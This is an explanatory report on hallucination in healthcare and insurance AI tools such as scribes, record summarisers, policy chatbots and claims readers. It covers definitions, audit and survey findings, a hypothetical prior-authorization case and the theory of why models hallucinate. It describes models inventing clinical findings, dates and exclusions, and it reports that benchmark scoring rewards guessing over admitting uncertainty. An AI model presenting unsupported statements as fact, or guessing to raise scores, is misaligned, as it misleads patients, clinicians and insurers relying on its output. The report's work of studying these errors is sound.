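# Hallucination in healthcare and insurance chatbots and claims tools: definition, measurement, detection and mitigation

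## How the tools work and what they draw on

A large language model is a program trained on text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Hospitals and doctors use these models to answer patients, write clinical notes and summarise records. Insurers use them to answer customers, read claims and assess applications. The material a model's output should be based on, such as the transcript of a consultation, a patient's record, an insurance policy or a claim file, is called the source. Models sometimes produce a statement, worded as fact, that neither the source nor established knowledge supports. Such a statement is usually called a hallucination.

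In healthcare and insurance, which are regulated fields, hallucinations can affect legal records and decisions about care and money. Once a doctor signs a note written by one of these tools, it becomes part of the patient's medical record. Other outputs bear on whether a patient goes to hospital that night or whether an insurer pays for a drug. The European insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or sound). The insurers cited hallucination more than any other risk, ahead of cybersecurity and data protection.

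### How a model produces text

A model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In symbols, it estimates P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token t given every token before it. Writing a two-page clinical note takes a thousand or more of these steps.

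The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. They then train it on sample answers and people's ratings of answers so that it follows instructions.

Suppose a model drafting a clinical note has just written "Alcohol:", and the patient mentioned in the consultation that she has two drinks a week. The model might assign a 92% probability to continuations that start with "2", 5% to those that start with "denies", and 3% to all others (the figures are invented). Most products choose partly at random, so about one draft in twenty would read "denies alcohol use". Always choosing the most likely token would remove the randomness, but that token can also be wrong. The basic procedure doesn't check whether the patient drinks, so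 once "denies" is written, the model adds the words that usually follow it and produces a sentence as well formed as the true one.

Fluent wording is therefore no sign of truth. Models reproduce grammar, medical vocabulary and the layout of a note almost perfectly because these are much the same across millions of documents, but a fact such as how much one patient drinks comes from a single conversation. Readers expect fluent text to be accurate because a person who can write a smooth cardiology letter has usually studied cardiology. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) also warns insurers that generated text can be grammatically convincing while including invented facts absent from the source, and that the same request can produce different answers.

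A model's output can draw on patterns stored in its weights during training and on text that a product supplies at the moment of use. The output does not show which of these a given sentence came from. Products differ largely in the text they supply, so this section describes them with that difference in mind.

### The products and their sources

A patient-facing chatbot answers questions such as "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" in seconds, and usually no clinician reads the answer before the patient acts on it. Some hospitals give the chatbot their own approved pages, and some connect it to the patient's record. If a hospital does neither, the answer comes from the model's training, and there is no document to check it against. A related tool drafts replies to messages patients send through a hospital's online portal, and a clinician can read each draft before it is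 sent.

Patient-facing chatbots and tools for portal messages often come from different suppliers. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 83% of hospitals with a patient-facing chatbot got it only from sources other than their electronic health record vendor. For portal messages, 77% used only the record vendor's tool. An outside chatbot probably has less of the patient's chart to work from.

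An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes how speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and generative AI then extracts the clinical details and arranges them as a structured note. According to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, the clinician reviews, edits and signs the draft. The language model works from the transcript, so if the transcript is wrong, a note can match it exactly and still misreport the patient. Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* reports a real case like the alcohol example above, from an Ontario hospital. The geriatrician Nihal Haque found that a scribe had recorded a patient who has two drinks a week as abstaining. Haque blamed the transcription and had noticed no errors in the summarising.

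Record summarisers condense years of notes, test results and letters from a patient's chart into about a page. The reader may be a nurse taking over a shift, a doctor at the next hospital or a patient going home with a discharge summary. These readers rely on the summary because they have no time to read the chart, which makes it hard for them to notice mistakes in the summary. The charts themselves contain old diagnoses that nobody removed, paragraphs that clinicians copied from one visit to the next, and entries that contradict each other.

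A customer asks an insurance policy chatbot whether their policy covers a burst pipe or a course of physiotherapy, then acts on the answer by paying for the repair, booking the treatment or deciding not to claim. The chatbot should answer from that customer's own policy, in the version in force and with any amendments, rather than from general knowledge about insurance, because two policies with the same name can exclude different things. Many insurers therefore use retrieval grounding, in which software first finds the relevant passages and the model answers from them. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's account of the European results, 38% of respondents use it. Another 27% neither retrieve documents this way nor retrain the model on their own data, though they may still paste a document into the request.

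A claims-file reader takes in claim forms, medical reports, invoices, letters and the notes of the claims handler (the adjuster). It returns a summary, a recommendation or a set of completed fields, such as injury type, treatment status and whether anyone has gone to court. The adjuster and the actuary who estimates the claim's final cost both act on this output. Filling in fields can hide a change of meaning, even though it looks safer than writing prose. Blier-Wong separates a claimant's description of pain, a doctor's diagnosis and an adjuster's assessment of the injury. If a tool records all three as a confirmed diagnosis, readers can't tell whether any clinician verified the injury.

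Health insurers use the same kind of tool to read medical records for prior authorization, the approval an insurer may require before treatment. The US National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, collected insurers' own descriptions of their tools in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. One company scans medical records to determine whether they meet clinical criteria. Another described a tool that extracts information from scanned clinical documents and displays it for a clinician, who must review and edit the output. A third was exploring models that summarise clinical notes.

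An underwriting assistant does similar work before there is any claim. It takes applications, inspection reports and medical reports and produces a summary or a list of facts, such as the age of a roof, the construction material and who occupies the building. An underwriter uses this output to set a price, add an exclusion or refuse cover. The applicant is the person best able to spot a false statement in the output but usually sees only the decision.

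### How many organisations use them

Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. They analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to an American Hospital Association survey run between April and October 2025, and weighted them to represent the country. Reported use is lower among individual doctors. AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians, questioned in January and February, and found that 72% had at least one AI application in their practice. Its headline figure of 81% covers "awareness or use". The table compares the two surveys by task, though their categories match only roughly.

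| Task | US hospitals, 2025 | US physicians, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 73% (AI scribes) | 28% (with charts and billing codes) |
| Billing codes from the chart | 45% | in the row above |
| Portal messages to patients | 42% | 19% |
| Discharge documents | 34% | 30% (with care plans and progress notes) |
| Chart summaries | 33% for nursing handoff, 26% for transfers of care | 28% |
| Patient-facing chatbot | 32% | no comparable figure |
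| Prior authorization requests | 30% | no comparable figure |

Much of the gap in the first row probably arises because one figure counts hospitals and the other counts physicians. A hospital can report using scribes when only some of its doctors do, and many of the physicians work outside hospitals. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) also counts hospitals. It covers the 2,784 US hospitals that use records software from Epic, the largest supplier, and finds that 62.6% had adopted a scribe by June 2025. That figure includes every hospital in a health system that had installed a scribe or begun to. Scribes still produce a large volume of notes. *Beyond human ears* cites one health system where more than 7,000 physicians used them in over 2.5 million patient encounters in 14 months.

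British general practitioners started using AI scribes later. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 of them in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in primary care* and found that 14% used a scribe and another 39% intended to. They recruited through an online network for doctors and warn that the sample may over-represent those who are keen on digital technology.

NAIC's survey of 93 US health insurers, answered between November 2024 and January 2025, found that 84% use AI or machine learning. This often-quoted figure is not a count of language models, because the survey's definition includes generalised linear models, a statistical method that actuaries used long before chatbots. In testimony to the New York State Assembly, NAIC gave a higher figure for health insurers, about 92%, along with 88% for car, 70% for home and 58% for life insurers. Those figures include companies that only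 plan to adopt AI.

A similar problem affects the survey's most contentious figure, the 12% of companies that NAIC's summary reports as using AI to deny prior authorizations. In the detailed answers from 76 companies selling individual policies, nine were using, planning or exploring this, and four of the nine had a system in operation. Using AI to review requests for approval was far more common. Of the 76 companies, 52 were using, planning or exploring it, and 29 had it in operation.

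EIOPA asked specifically about generative AI, so its survey is the better guide to language models. Nearly two-thirds of the European insurers surveyed used it, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Of the uses they reported, 64% were internal, including data extraction from medical reports and assistants for underwriters, and 36% were customer-facing. DLA Piper reports a total of 957 uses and says those already in production include chatbots that give information on claims.

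### One patient, from the visit to the insurer's answer

The products use one another's output, so a false sentence can pass between them. In a hypothetical case, a woman with migraine tells her doctor that she took topiramate, an inexpensive preventive drug, for three weeks and stopped because it left her confused. The doctor wants to prescribe a newer and much more expensive injection. Her insurer requires prior authorization and pays for the injection only after a cheaper drug has failed, a rule called step therapy.

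The scribe's draft contains the line "Tolerating topiramate well." Speech recognition may have dropped a "not", or the model may have completed the line with its usual ending. The doctor, already running late, skims the note and signs it, which puts the line in the medical record under the doctor's name. Among the British doctors who used scribes, 38% told Blease and colleagues that errors were more common with several patients or carers in the room, and 35% said the same of complex medical histories.

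Next, the hospital's software drafts the authorization request from the chart and repeats the line. The model has made nothing up at this step, because the statement is in its source. Anyone who checks the request against the chart will find that they agree. The same is true of every later summary of her chart, and of the output of a life insurer's underwriting assistant that processes it five years later.

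At the insurer, a claims tool reads the request and the attached notes. One company told NAIC that AI helps its clinicians find relevant information in medical records, and that it already uses this function for step therapy requests. In this case, the tool reports that the patient tried the cheaper drug and that the drug did not fail. The tool could also have introduced an error by misreading a correct note. A person then decides. Several insurers told NAIC that only people make denials, and California law requires a licensed human reviewer for decisions about medical necessity. But here the extracted answer matches the signed note, so the reviewer refuses the request.

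The patient receives a letter and asks the insurer's chatbot how to appeal. If the chatbot gave the wrong deadline, that would be a second false statement, unrelated to the first. Few patients appeal at all. *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight* (Recamara, 2026) reports an analysis of US marketplace plans by the health policy organisation KFF, which found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023 and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials that patients appealed. These figures cover claims of every kind, most of which involved no language model. If the patient does appeal, she has to show that her doctor's note is wrong, and the best evidence is the recording of the visit, if anyone kept it.

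## What counts as a hallucination

If the scribe's model made up the line "Tolerating topiramate well" in the migraine example, it was a hallucination in the doctor's note but not in the authorization request that copied it. To classify an error, a reviewer has to know what information the model was given as well as what is true.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that neither the source nor established knowledge supports. Questions and expressions of doubt do not count. For example, if a recording is unclear, "possible penicillin allergy, please confirm" is not a hallucination.

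The sources that can support a statement depend on what it claims. A reference book supports "metformin treats type 2 diabetes", so a note may contain that sentence even if nobody said it. But only the conversation or the patient's record can support "this patient takes metformin".

Some statements need support from both the source and established knowledge. Suppose a patient says he takes Zestril, and a drug dictionary lists Zestril as a brand of lisinopril. The transcript and the dictionary together support the statement "takes lisinopril", but neither does alone. A statement is a hallucination if the source and established knowledge combined do not support it. The strictest kind of support is entailment. A passage entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the passage is true.

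The definition combines two tests, and a statement can pass one and fail the other. A statement is faithful if it agrees with its source, even if the source is wrong, and factual if it is true, whatever the source contains.

| Combination | Example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and true | A patient describes her penicillin allergy, and the note lists it. | No |
| Faithful but false | The chart wrongly shows topiramate as well tolerated, and the authorization request repeats this. | No, the error was already in the source |
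| Unfaithful but true | Nobody mentions smoking. The note contains "never smoked", and the patient never has. | Yes |
| Unfaithful and false | A home policy covers burst pipes, and the chatbot tells the customer that it excludes them. | Yes |

For questions about an insurance policy, the contract largely determines what is true, so an answer faithful to the right policy is normally factual too. But if the software retrieves last year's version, an answer can be faithful to that text and still be factually wrong.

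Theorists sometimes use a much broader definition. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) defines a function f that gives the single correct output for every input s. A model h hallucinates if, at every stage of training i, there is some input for which h[i](s) ≠ f(s). Any wrong answer counts, including a slip in arithmetic. The definition suits mathematical proofs but fits clinical notes poorly, because one consultation can have many acceptable notes.

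### Intrinsic, extrinsic and "confabulation"

Researchers also classify hallucinations by how they relate to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor rules out. Cossio illustrates both with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Writing in a summary that the regulator rejected the vaccine would be an intrinsic hallucination, while adding that China started testing a COVID-19 vaccine would be an extrinsic one.

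The second example is true, since China did test COVID-19 vaccines, so it doesn't fit Cossio's other description of extrinsic hallucinations as introducing things that do not exist. Cossio acknowledges that definitions across the field overlap and vary, which makes results hard to compare.

Some evaluators use "hallucination" only for the extrinsic kind. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a purchasing test in which AI scribes wrote notes from the same two simulated consultations. Evaluators found hallucinations in the notes of nine of the 20 vendors that the province approved. They classed recording a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed as "incorrect information", and found this error in the notes of 12. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith,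 2025) makes a similar distinction for GPT-4, a model since surpassed. Of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, 42% contained hallucinations and 10% contained inaccuracies. Many of those inaccuracies would also be hallucinations under the definition used here.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" instead of "hallucination". In its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI, NIST applies the word to false content that a system presents confidently, and to output that departs from the input or contradicts what the system wrote earlier. Psychiatrists use the same word when patients with memory loss fill the gaps with false memories without intending to deceive. According to AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate*, the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton recommended the term to medical readers as closer to clinical usage.

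Critics object to "hallucination" because it compares a language model to a person who perceives things. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* repeats this objection and cites three philosophers, Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who prefer "bullshit", meaning speech produced without regard for accuracy. "Confabulation" also borrows from human psychology. "Hallucination" remains the usual word, and changing it would not settle which errors the term should cover.

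### Errors of other kinds

An omission is something important in the source that the output leaves out. In the Ontario test, notes from 17 of the 20 vendors missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations. A reviewer can find a hallucination by checking each line of the note against the recording, but to find an omission, they have to start from the recording and check what the note lacks. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes a consultation where the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered. The note recorded a prescription but left out the allergy status. If the patient had allergies and the model had filled the gap with "no known allergies", the omission would have become a hallucination.

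Transcription errors happen before the language model writes the note. Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, found AI scribes mistranscribing drug names and diagnoses, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). A note that copies such an error is faithful to the transcript but not to the conversation, and the note alone may not show whether the speech recognition or the language model caused the error. In one note audited by Fox and colleagues, the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, which looks like a transcription error. In another, the patient's ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Those names sound less alike, so it is more plausible that the language model invented the drug. Someone would have to compare the recording, the transcript and the note to establish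 the cause of either error.

Out-of-date knowledge was once correct. For example, a chatbot may give a dose that guidelines recommended when its developers collected the training text but have since lowered. The answer fails the factuality test, but a real document once supported it, and giving the chatbot newer documents can correct it. Cossio classes outdated facts as hallucinations, along with other errors about time. His example is a model's claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, which was never true and so is an invention rather than outdated knowledge.

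A wrong prediction is another kind of error, as a lawsuit over UnitedHealthcare's coverage algorithm illustrates. In November 2023 the estates of two people who had belonged to the insurer's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people, sued its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company stopped paying for care that patients' doctors still considered necessary, relying on nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home or similar care after leaving hospital.

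They also allege an error rate of 90%, based on the share of denials that patients overturned on appeal. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably tend to have stronger cases, so the figure isn't a reliable error rate for all the estimates. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims and allowed those based on the insurance contract to proceed.

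Suppose the algorithm estimates 14 days and the patient needs 30. The estimate is wrong, and relying on it could do serious harm, but it is a forecast calculated from data about earlier patients, not invented text. If a language model then wrote to the family that "your doctor expects you home within 14 days" when the doctor had given no date, that sentence would be a hallucination.

### Five hard cases

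Fox and colleagues found notes from telephone consultations that recorded physical examinations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. The patient may well have had that rash, but the model falsely presented the patient's account of it as a clinician's finding. This is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the clinician's statement that they could not examine the patient.

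The second case involves a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still. A clinician proposed one, immediately took it back ("sorry yeah not a thumb spica") and chose a wrist brace. Notes from two of the three products recorded the thumb spica as applied. Because the clinician said the words, a checker that looks for a matching phrase in the transcript would find one. But the conversation as a whole contradicts the note, so this is also a hallucination. Fox and colleagues could not fit it into any of their categories, which came from earlier studies of scribe errors. All the examples came from a single consultation, so they identified it as a type of failure but gave no rate.

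Another note changed a patient's "yesterday" to "August 9, 2026". This is a sound inference if the source includes the correct visit date, but an extrinsic hallucination if the source has no visit date. A scribe in a real clinic usually has the visit date, whereas the products in the audit had only recorded or scripted consultations and counted back from the day the researchers ran them. Another note's change of "last December" to December 2025 is harder to excuse because it conflicted with the age the patient had given.

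In the Ontario test, some notes contained "no masses found" although nobody had discussed masses. This is an extrinsic hallucination because it reports the result of a check that the recording does not contain, even though the phrase is common in examination notes and may have been true of the simulated patient. The same finding would be faithful in a sample consultation published by the scribe vendor Augnito, where the doctor presses on the patient's abdomen and says, "No palpable masses."

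The last case concerns the standard car insurance policy that Quebec drivers share, on which researchers have tested language models. Suppose a chatbot tells a driver that this policy excludes any accident in which a friend was driving, when it has no such exclusion. The claim contradicts the policy and so isn't extrinsic, even though the policy never mentions the supposed exclusion. A complete policy lists its own exclusions, so one that isn't in the policy or its amendments doesn't exist. By contrast, a consultation transcript that doesn't mention smoking leaves open whether the patient smokes. To check the chatbot's claim, a reviewer needs the whole contract, including amendments, and not just the passages the software retrieved.

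### Whether a true but unsupported statement should count

The note with "never smoked" in the table was correct by luck. Some readers will feel that a true sentence can't be an error. The argument for counting it in a medical record runs as follows:

1. Later readers use the record as evidence of what clinicians saw, heard, did and decided.
2. They assume that each plain statement in a signed note rests on something of that kind, such as a question the patient answered or an examination.
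3. A statement that the model made up rests on nothing of that kind, even if it is true.
4. Readers can't distinguish it from the supported statements around it, because the wording is the same.
5. It therefore misleads them about the evidence, which makes it an error in the record whether or not it is true.

An unsupported statement such as "No masses found" should count as a hallucination even if the patient has no masses, because the next doctor will believe that a colleague has checked and may not check again. Counting such statements is also practical, because a reviewer with the recording can test whether a statement has support but usually can't test whether it is true of the patient.

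The main objection is that clinicians infer all the time. A doctor who hears about burning pain after meals and months of daily ibuprofen may write down a suspected ulcer, even if neither doctor nor patient mentioned one. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), written for Augnito by Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, argues that reviewers who demand explicit words in the transcript will penalize good medical reasoning, and that models trained to satisfy them may produce incomplete notes.

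Their alternative sorts statements into five tiers. It accepts the first three, which are direct restatements, paraphrases and equivalent drug names, and reasonable inferences. It rejects the last two, which are speculation with no basis in the conversation and contradictions. To test the idea, they had a language model judge notes from 100 consultations twice. The first set of instructions treated anything not directly stated as a hallucination, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The second allowed inference and gave the judge medical reference material, and the rate fell to 9.1%. Human reviewers found a rate of 10.4%.

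This is good evidence that a literal standard flags too much. The literal judge rejected "nausea without emesis" for a patient who reported nausea and no vomiting. The same evidence is weaker support for the second judge, because two reviewers can report similar average rates while flagging different statements. Augnito also has a commercial interest in a standard that yields lower rates.

The objection works best against a version of the third premise that accepts only explicit words as a basis. A translation into medical language has a basis in the conversation, and the definition already allows for it by combining the source with established knowledge. Diagnoses are harder. The five-tier scheme gives "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an acceptable inference, but Augnito's sample note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" without the "likely", although the doctor was still ordering tests and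 had not named the condition. In *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* (2026), the physician Lourdes Bahamonde separates what a clinician observed, inferred and verified. A note that labels an inference as an inference doesn't mislead readers about the evidence. It also matters who made the inference. Clinicians make inferences, which is a reason to record their reasoning, but a diagnosis that the model adds becomes the clinician's own only if the clinician notices it and agrees.

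Inference is even less justified for events, because medical knowledge can support a claim about what a doctor would usually do, but not that this doctor did it. Vachhani and colleagues accept "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because guidelines recommend it, even though the doctor never mentioned a referral. Ontario's evaluators treated invented therapy referrals and invented blood tests as hallucinations, which is the better rule for a record of a doctor's decisions. A tool could still suggest the referral separately from that record.

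The sample note also contains "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means smoking a pack of cigarettes a day for a year. The patient said only that he smoked for about 15 years, so the model had no basis for the amount. A reviewer inclined to accept medical-sounding inferences could easily miss this.

### Sorting errors by type or by harm

Auditors often sort errors in clinical notes into four classes. Fox and colleagues credit the scheme to Hose and colleagues, who published it in 2025 as a patient-safety classification for generative AI. The first three examples below come from the audit, and the fourth is invented.

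| Class | Example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patient answers a question about allergies, and the note leaves the answer out. | No |
| Addition | The note contains a line about disturbed sleep, which nobody mentioned. | Yes, usually extrinsic |
| Wrong output | The clinic still has to arrange a heart tracing, and the note records it as done that day. | Often, usually intrinsic |
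| Irrelevant or misplaced text | Correct advice about diet appears in the list of medicines. | Usually not |

Wrong output is the least clear-cut class for this purpose because it can also include a misheard drug name. Misplaced text also needs care because a new heading can change its meaning, as happened in the telephone consultations when patients' own accounts of symptoms appeared under examination findings.

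The scheme helps developers find the causes of errors, but it does not show how serious each error is. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so the false entry could lead them to withhold an important treatment. An invented remark about sleep belongs to the same class but may have no effect on care. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) includes potential harm in its account of the term, which it describes as incorrect or misleading medical information that could adversely affect clinical decisions and patient outcomes.

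Judging by harm can make a set of errors look much less alarming. Only a third of the GPT-4 summaries that Kornblith studied were free of errors, yet the errors in the study averaged 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and only three scored 4 or more, the level for possible permanent harm. Fox and colleagues tested products in use in 2026 and graded 476 of 617 errors as critical, meaning they could plausibly change clinical action or safety. Fox and colleagues used a different scale and had already filtered out errors that seemed unimportant, so the two results don't show that newer tools are more dangerous.

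It is also harder to agree on how harmful an error is than on what type it is. Of 44 findings about invented calendar dates, the models that checked the errors rated two as highly important, while grading against a written clinical scale made 12 of the same 44 critical. The harm depends on who reads the note and why. A doctor treating back pain may not care whether it began on the 9th or the 10th of August, but if the patient's insurance started on the 10th and excludes earlier conditions, the invented date could decide the claim.

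## Why language models make things up

A language model would state some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the best-known explanation. Three of the four were at OpenAI when they wrote it, and *Nature* published their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), in April 2026. The argument runs as follows:

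1. Developers first train a model to match the probabilities of a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining.
2. Anyone can use such a model to sort valid statements from false ones, by accepting those to which it gives a high probability.
3. Writing valid statements is at least as hard as sorting them. If the model sorts one kind of statement badly, it will also write false statements of that kind.
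4. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't sort statements about them unless it has seen the answer.
5. A pretrained model therefore writes falsehoods about such facts, however accurate its training text.
6. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests score that answer as zero.
7. Developers who choose between models by their test scores therefore favour models that guess.

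A mathematical proof supports steps 2 to 5, but the last step is a claim about how developers behave and needs a different kind of evidence.

### Why writing is at least as hard as sorting

The proof considers only plausible texts and divides them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. It then imagines a sorting test. Half the items come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are random picks from E. The model counts as accepting an item if it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The main result is:

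err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_sort is the share of test items it sorts wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in real writing.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to wrong answers is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the model sorts 15% of the test items wrongly and δ is 1%, at least 30% − 0.5% − 1%, or about 28%, of its answers will be false.

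The factor of two comes from the two kinds of sorting mistake. When the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model therefore writes the error more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

When the model rejects a valid text, calibration links that mistake to the errors it generates. A calibrated model produces low-probability texts about as often as they appear in real writing. Because each valid text among them has such a low probability, together they can make up only a small part of that share, at most |V|/|E|, and errors make up the rest.

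Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model generated high-probability texts too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up together would improve its fit to the training text, and training adjusts the weights towards a better fit.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't infer one from a person's name. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples containing a fact that appears exactly once in the training data.

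The estimate uses an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large sample concern people whose birthday is mentioned only once, then about a fifth of further mentions will concern people who aren't in the sample. The share of facts seen once is therefore a rough estimate of how much the model has never seen, though the model may well have memorised some of the facts it saw once.

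With at least 99% probability, the following holds for N training examples, where |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then the singleton rate, sr, is 20%, the second term is about 0.5% and the third is about 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model would give a false date at least 18% of the time. A companion result proves that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so the lower limit can't be raised much. With only a million mentions and the same singleton rate, the lower limit falls below 8%.

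The same reasoning suggests that a chatbot answering from its training will be more reliable on the usual dose of a common drug than on a small insurer's deadline for appeals. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning has a limit, because models have often invented academic references even though real ones usually appear many times, on publishers' sites, in reading lists and in other papers. They suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

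Some errors don't involve rare facts. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three in ten separate trials. The correct answer is one. Models process tokens rather than letters, which makes letters harder to count. A related model that reasons step by step spelled out the word and answered correctly.

### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers train models to be helpful and accurate, which reduces hallucination considerably. Some of it remains, and the way tests are scored helps explain why. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

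Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave a little. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the research, shows the effect on a test of short factual questions called SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |

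A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the older model first, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

The *Nature* version adds an experiment on four more capable models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then compared its two answers and declined to reply if they disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell from about 28% to 9%, and its right answers from 71% to 61%. A hospital might gladly accept that tradeoff, but a developer competing on accuracy would lose ten percentage points.

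This shows that the incentive exists, but it is weaker evidence that the incentive causes most of the remaining hallucination, because developers also use other measures and tests. Kalai and colleagues also told the models how the test would score errors. When the test deducted three points for each error, all four models scored below zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. Perhaps the models had learned to guess too thoroughly for an instruction to undo it, or they could not identify which of their answers were doubtful.

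### Objections, and whether hallucination is inevitable

Pretraining trains a language model only to match text. Abbott, in *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post responding to OpenAI, objects that OpenAI's argument confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. The proof separates the two by considering only plausible texts and how many of them are false. Abbott's objection applies better to informal summaries, which can give the impression that pretraining is meant to produce true statements and falls short.

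A more technical criticism concerns the 2025 theorem's predecessor, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound has an error term that grows with the amount of training text, so with enough text it guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala avoided this with a further assumption about probabilities. In the 2025 theorem, the corresponding term shrinks as the text grows, which removes the problem for facts like birthdays. But that theorem assumes that every answer is random and independent of the others, which is seldom true of medical facts. Drugs of one class often share side effects and name endings, so a model can sometimes work out a fact it has never seen.

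Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on whether the model may decline to answer. A model that must answer everything will sometimes be wrong, because nobody has recorded the answers to some questions. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, such a program must be badly calibrated, so pretraining alone would not produce it. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not change this, because the proof already allows for it. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have only been pretrained.

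Other researchers maintain that hallucination is inevitable for every model, and part of this dispute is about definitions. Cossio's survey defines hallucination broadly, as any output other than the single correct one. "I don't know" would then usually count, so no amount of caution could bring the rate to zero. This report does not count it, because it presents nothing false as fact. Caution can still make a tool less useful, and a scribe that left every line blank would be useless even though it never hallucinated.

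### Empty sections and unclear recordings

This theory fits a chatbot that answers from its training well. AI scribes, summarisers and claims tools work from a source, and the way people use them also causes hallucinations.

One is a template with a section that the conversation never filled. Suppose a visit takes place by telephone and the template includes the heading "Examination". When the model reaches that heading, it calculates the next token from both the transcript and patterns in the notes it trained on. In those notes, findings nearly always follow the heading, because clinicians usually leave it out when they haven't examined the patient. If the transcript contains nothing about an examination, the model is likely to follow the pattern and write findings. This would explain the examination findings that Fox and colleagues saw in notes of telephone calls, and "no masses found"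 in the Ontario test, although neither investigation traced the cause.

A required field in a claims tool can work like a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". If the software rejects a form with no date of first symptoms, the model has to produce a date even when the file has none.

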